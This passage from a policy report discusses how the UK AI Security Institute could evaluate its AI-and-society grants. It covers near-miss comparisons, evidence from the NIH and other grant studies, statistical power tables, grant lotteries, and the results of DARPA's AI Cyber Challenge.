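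The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four functions, resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting, which can also be used to look for gaps. Caltech's work on screening is meant to help society resist an attack, and the Nottingham project on learning from incidents should help it adapt. None of the 31 titles on the UK and AI Safety Fund lists is plainly about recovery. A study of how a council could restart benefit payments after an AI-assisted attack would help fill that gap, and wouldn't need access to an AI model.

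*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by Irregular, a security company that works with AI laboratories, supports some of the cheaper projects. The company found that the most cost-effective priorities were basic ones, such as shared resources, ways to assess systems, and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important priorities tended to need governments or large institutions, and many were among the hardest to carry out. Confidential computing was important but needed deep technical research, as in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Irregular would probably benefit if funders spent more on AI security, but that doesn't explain why it rated cheap shared resources so highly.

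### Comparing winners with near misses

Experts can judge whether a subject deserves funding, but their opinion doesn't show whether a grant changed anything. To measure a grant's effect, a funder has to estimate what the same team would have done without it. Comparing funded teams with all rejected applicants is misleading, because the funded teams had better proposals and might have done well anyway.

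A fairer method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares the applicants just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. Suppose a panel ranks 82 bids and the funder can afford 20. The bids in 19th and 22nd place are probably of similar quality, and a different reviewer might have reversed their order. If the team in 19th place later does much better than the team in 22nd, the money is a likely reason.

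Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used it to study the main American funder of medical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They examined applications from 1980 to 2000 for the NIH's standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million. Winning a grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This is probably because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and did much of their research anyway.

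Smaller grants can make more of a difference when the recipients have fewer alternatives. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell compared small technology companies that had applied to the US Department of Energy. An early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

The UK's systemic grants were closer in size to the grants Howell studied, and in late 2024 few other funders supported research on how AI might disrupt courts or clinics. A large effect is therefore more plausible for the UK grants than for the NIH's. However, the Challenge Fund may have given some unsuccessful teams another chance at funding soon afterwards.

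British officials already know how to make such comparisons. Ipsos' *Smart Grants Programme Evaluation* (2026) compared companies that won innovation grants from Innovate UK with companies that had applied and been turned down. Innovate UK also helped to run AISI's competition. UKRI's *Smart Grant impact evaluation report* concludes that the programme increased research and development and contributed to business growth, and that results varied from project to project.

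Ipsos could follow both groups through official data on wages, turnover and research spending. AISI couldn't rely on the same data, because universities lead most of its projects and turnover is a poor measure of whether a university study was useful. AISI would have to ask the losing teams what happened to their ideas.

### What the 82 British bids could show

AISI and UKRI should have the expert panel's assessments of all 82 shortlisted bids, which are the main thing they need for an evaluation. Three years after the competition, they could ask every team whether its project went ahead, whether it attracted more money, and whether a hospital, regulator or employer has used the results. People who didn't know which teams had won could then judge the answers.

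AISI made the final choice and may have passed over some highly ranked bids. Jacob and Lefgren had a similar problem, because the NIH sometimes funds applications out of rank order. To estimate the effect of the funding, they used each application's position relative to the cut-off as well as the final decision. AISI could do the same if it kept the panel's original ranking.

Disagreement among reviewers makes it fairer to compare bids just above the funding line with those just below it. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) describes a trial in which applicants reviewed one another's bids. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of their scores was only 0.4 with three reviewers and rose to 0.7 with nine. So with few reviewers per bid, chance helps decide which bids land just above the line. This is useful to an evaluator, who wants to compare two groups that differ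 mainly by chance.

The bigger problem is the small number of grants. Suppose half the winners later attracted further funding, compared with a quarter of similar teams that lost. That would be a large effect, but the next table shows how uncertain the result would be. The last column gives the range of true effects consistent with the result at the usual 95% level.

| Comparison | Observed difference | Margin of error | Plausible true effect |
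|---|---|---|---|
| 20 winners and 20 near misses | 25 percentage points | About ±29 | From −4 to 54 points |
| 20 winners and all 62 losers | 25 points | About ±24 | From 1 to 49 points |
| 60 winners and 60 near misses | 25 points | About ±17 | From 8 to 42 points |

With 20 teams on each side, even a doubling of the success rate wouldn't rule out that the grants had no effect. Including all 62 losing teams would reduce the uncertainty slightly, but it would bring back the original problem that the lowest-ranked bids were probably weaker to begin with. The comparison would be even rougher because only a few of the 20 winners were near the cut-off.

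Rare results are even harder to interpret. If two grant winners persuaded a regulator to change its rules and no narrowly rejected applicant did, chance could easily explain the difference. Yet one such change might be worth more than the whole £4 million. An evaluator would have to investigate both cases in detail, asking the regulator's staff when they first considered the change and what persuaded them.

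About 60 teams in each group would be enough to detect an effect of this size most of the time. The Alignment Project funded that many in its first round and had hundreds of unsuccessful applicants, so AISI could evaluate its model-safety grants much more convincingly than its systemic ones. To evaluate grants for research on society, AISI would have to combine several rounds, perhaps including rounds from other countries. Funders would need to agree in advance to keep their rankings and ask applicants the same questions.

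The comparison also applies only to bids near the cut-off. Comparing the 19th bid with the 22nd doesn't show how much difference AISI's money made to the best bid. That bid might have found another funder within weeks, in which case the money changed little, or it might have produced the programme's most valuable result.

A lottery among similar bids, which AISI had said it might use for its shortlist, would give an even cleaner comparison. The British Academy has used this method for small research grants since 2022, in a trial that will continue until 2028 (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). The UK Metascience Unit isn't convinced that lotteries greatly improve how funders choose. But a lottery can help a funder learn what its grants achieve, because chance alone decides which bids in the draw are funded.

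If AISI did draw lots for some places on its shortlist of 82, it could compare the teams that won the draw with those that lost. Any difference between the two groups would be small, because most of the shortlisted teams got no money either.

### A contest with a score

The AI Cyber Challenge shows how much easier it is to measure success when everybody works on the same task. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered prizes for AI systems that could find and repair flaws in software without human help. The semi-final took place in August 2024 and the final a year later, with seven teams. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. DARPA published these results:

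| Result | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found that nobody had planted | 1 | 18 |

The share of planted flaws that the teams found rose from 37% to more than three-quarters. In the final, teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. The average cost was about $152 per task, which a hospital could compare with what it pays a security consultant. The teams also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11 of them. This is perhaps the best result, because those flaws could have put users at risk.

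Even these figures don't measure how much difference the contest made. AI models got much better at programming between the two rounds, so the teams' scores would probably have risen without any prize. The $152 covers only the cost of running a finished system, and leaves out the $29.5 million in prizes and the two years the teams spent building their systems. A repair also protects people only once the software's maintainers accept it and users install the update.

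Few projects on AI in society could be scored this way. Gina Neff's team is helping British unions monitor AI at work, but nobody can plant 70 known problems in a workplace and count how many the staff find. A good method might reveal more problems than a poor one, so a rise in complaints could indicate success. Workplaces also differ, and the effects of a badly designed shift system may take months to appear.

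Some parts of social research can be scored. The Canadian team building a tool for courts can measure how often it recognises a fake recording and how often it wrongly flags a real one as fake. SecureBio can time how long a sewage sample takes to produce an alert. These scores cover only the tools. Finding out whether judges use the warnings sensibly, or whether health officials act on an alert, would take a study in real courts and health agencies.
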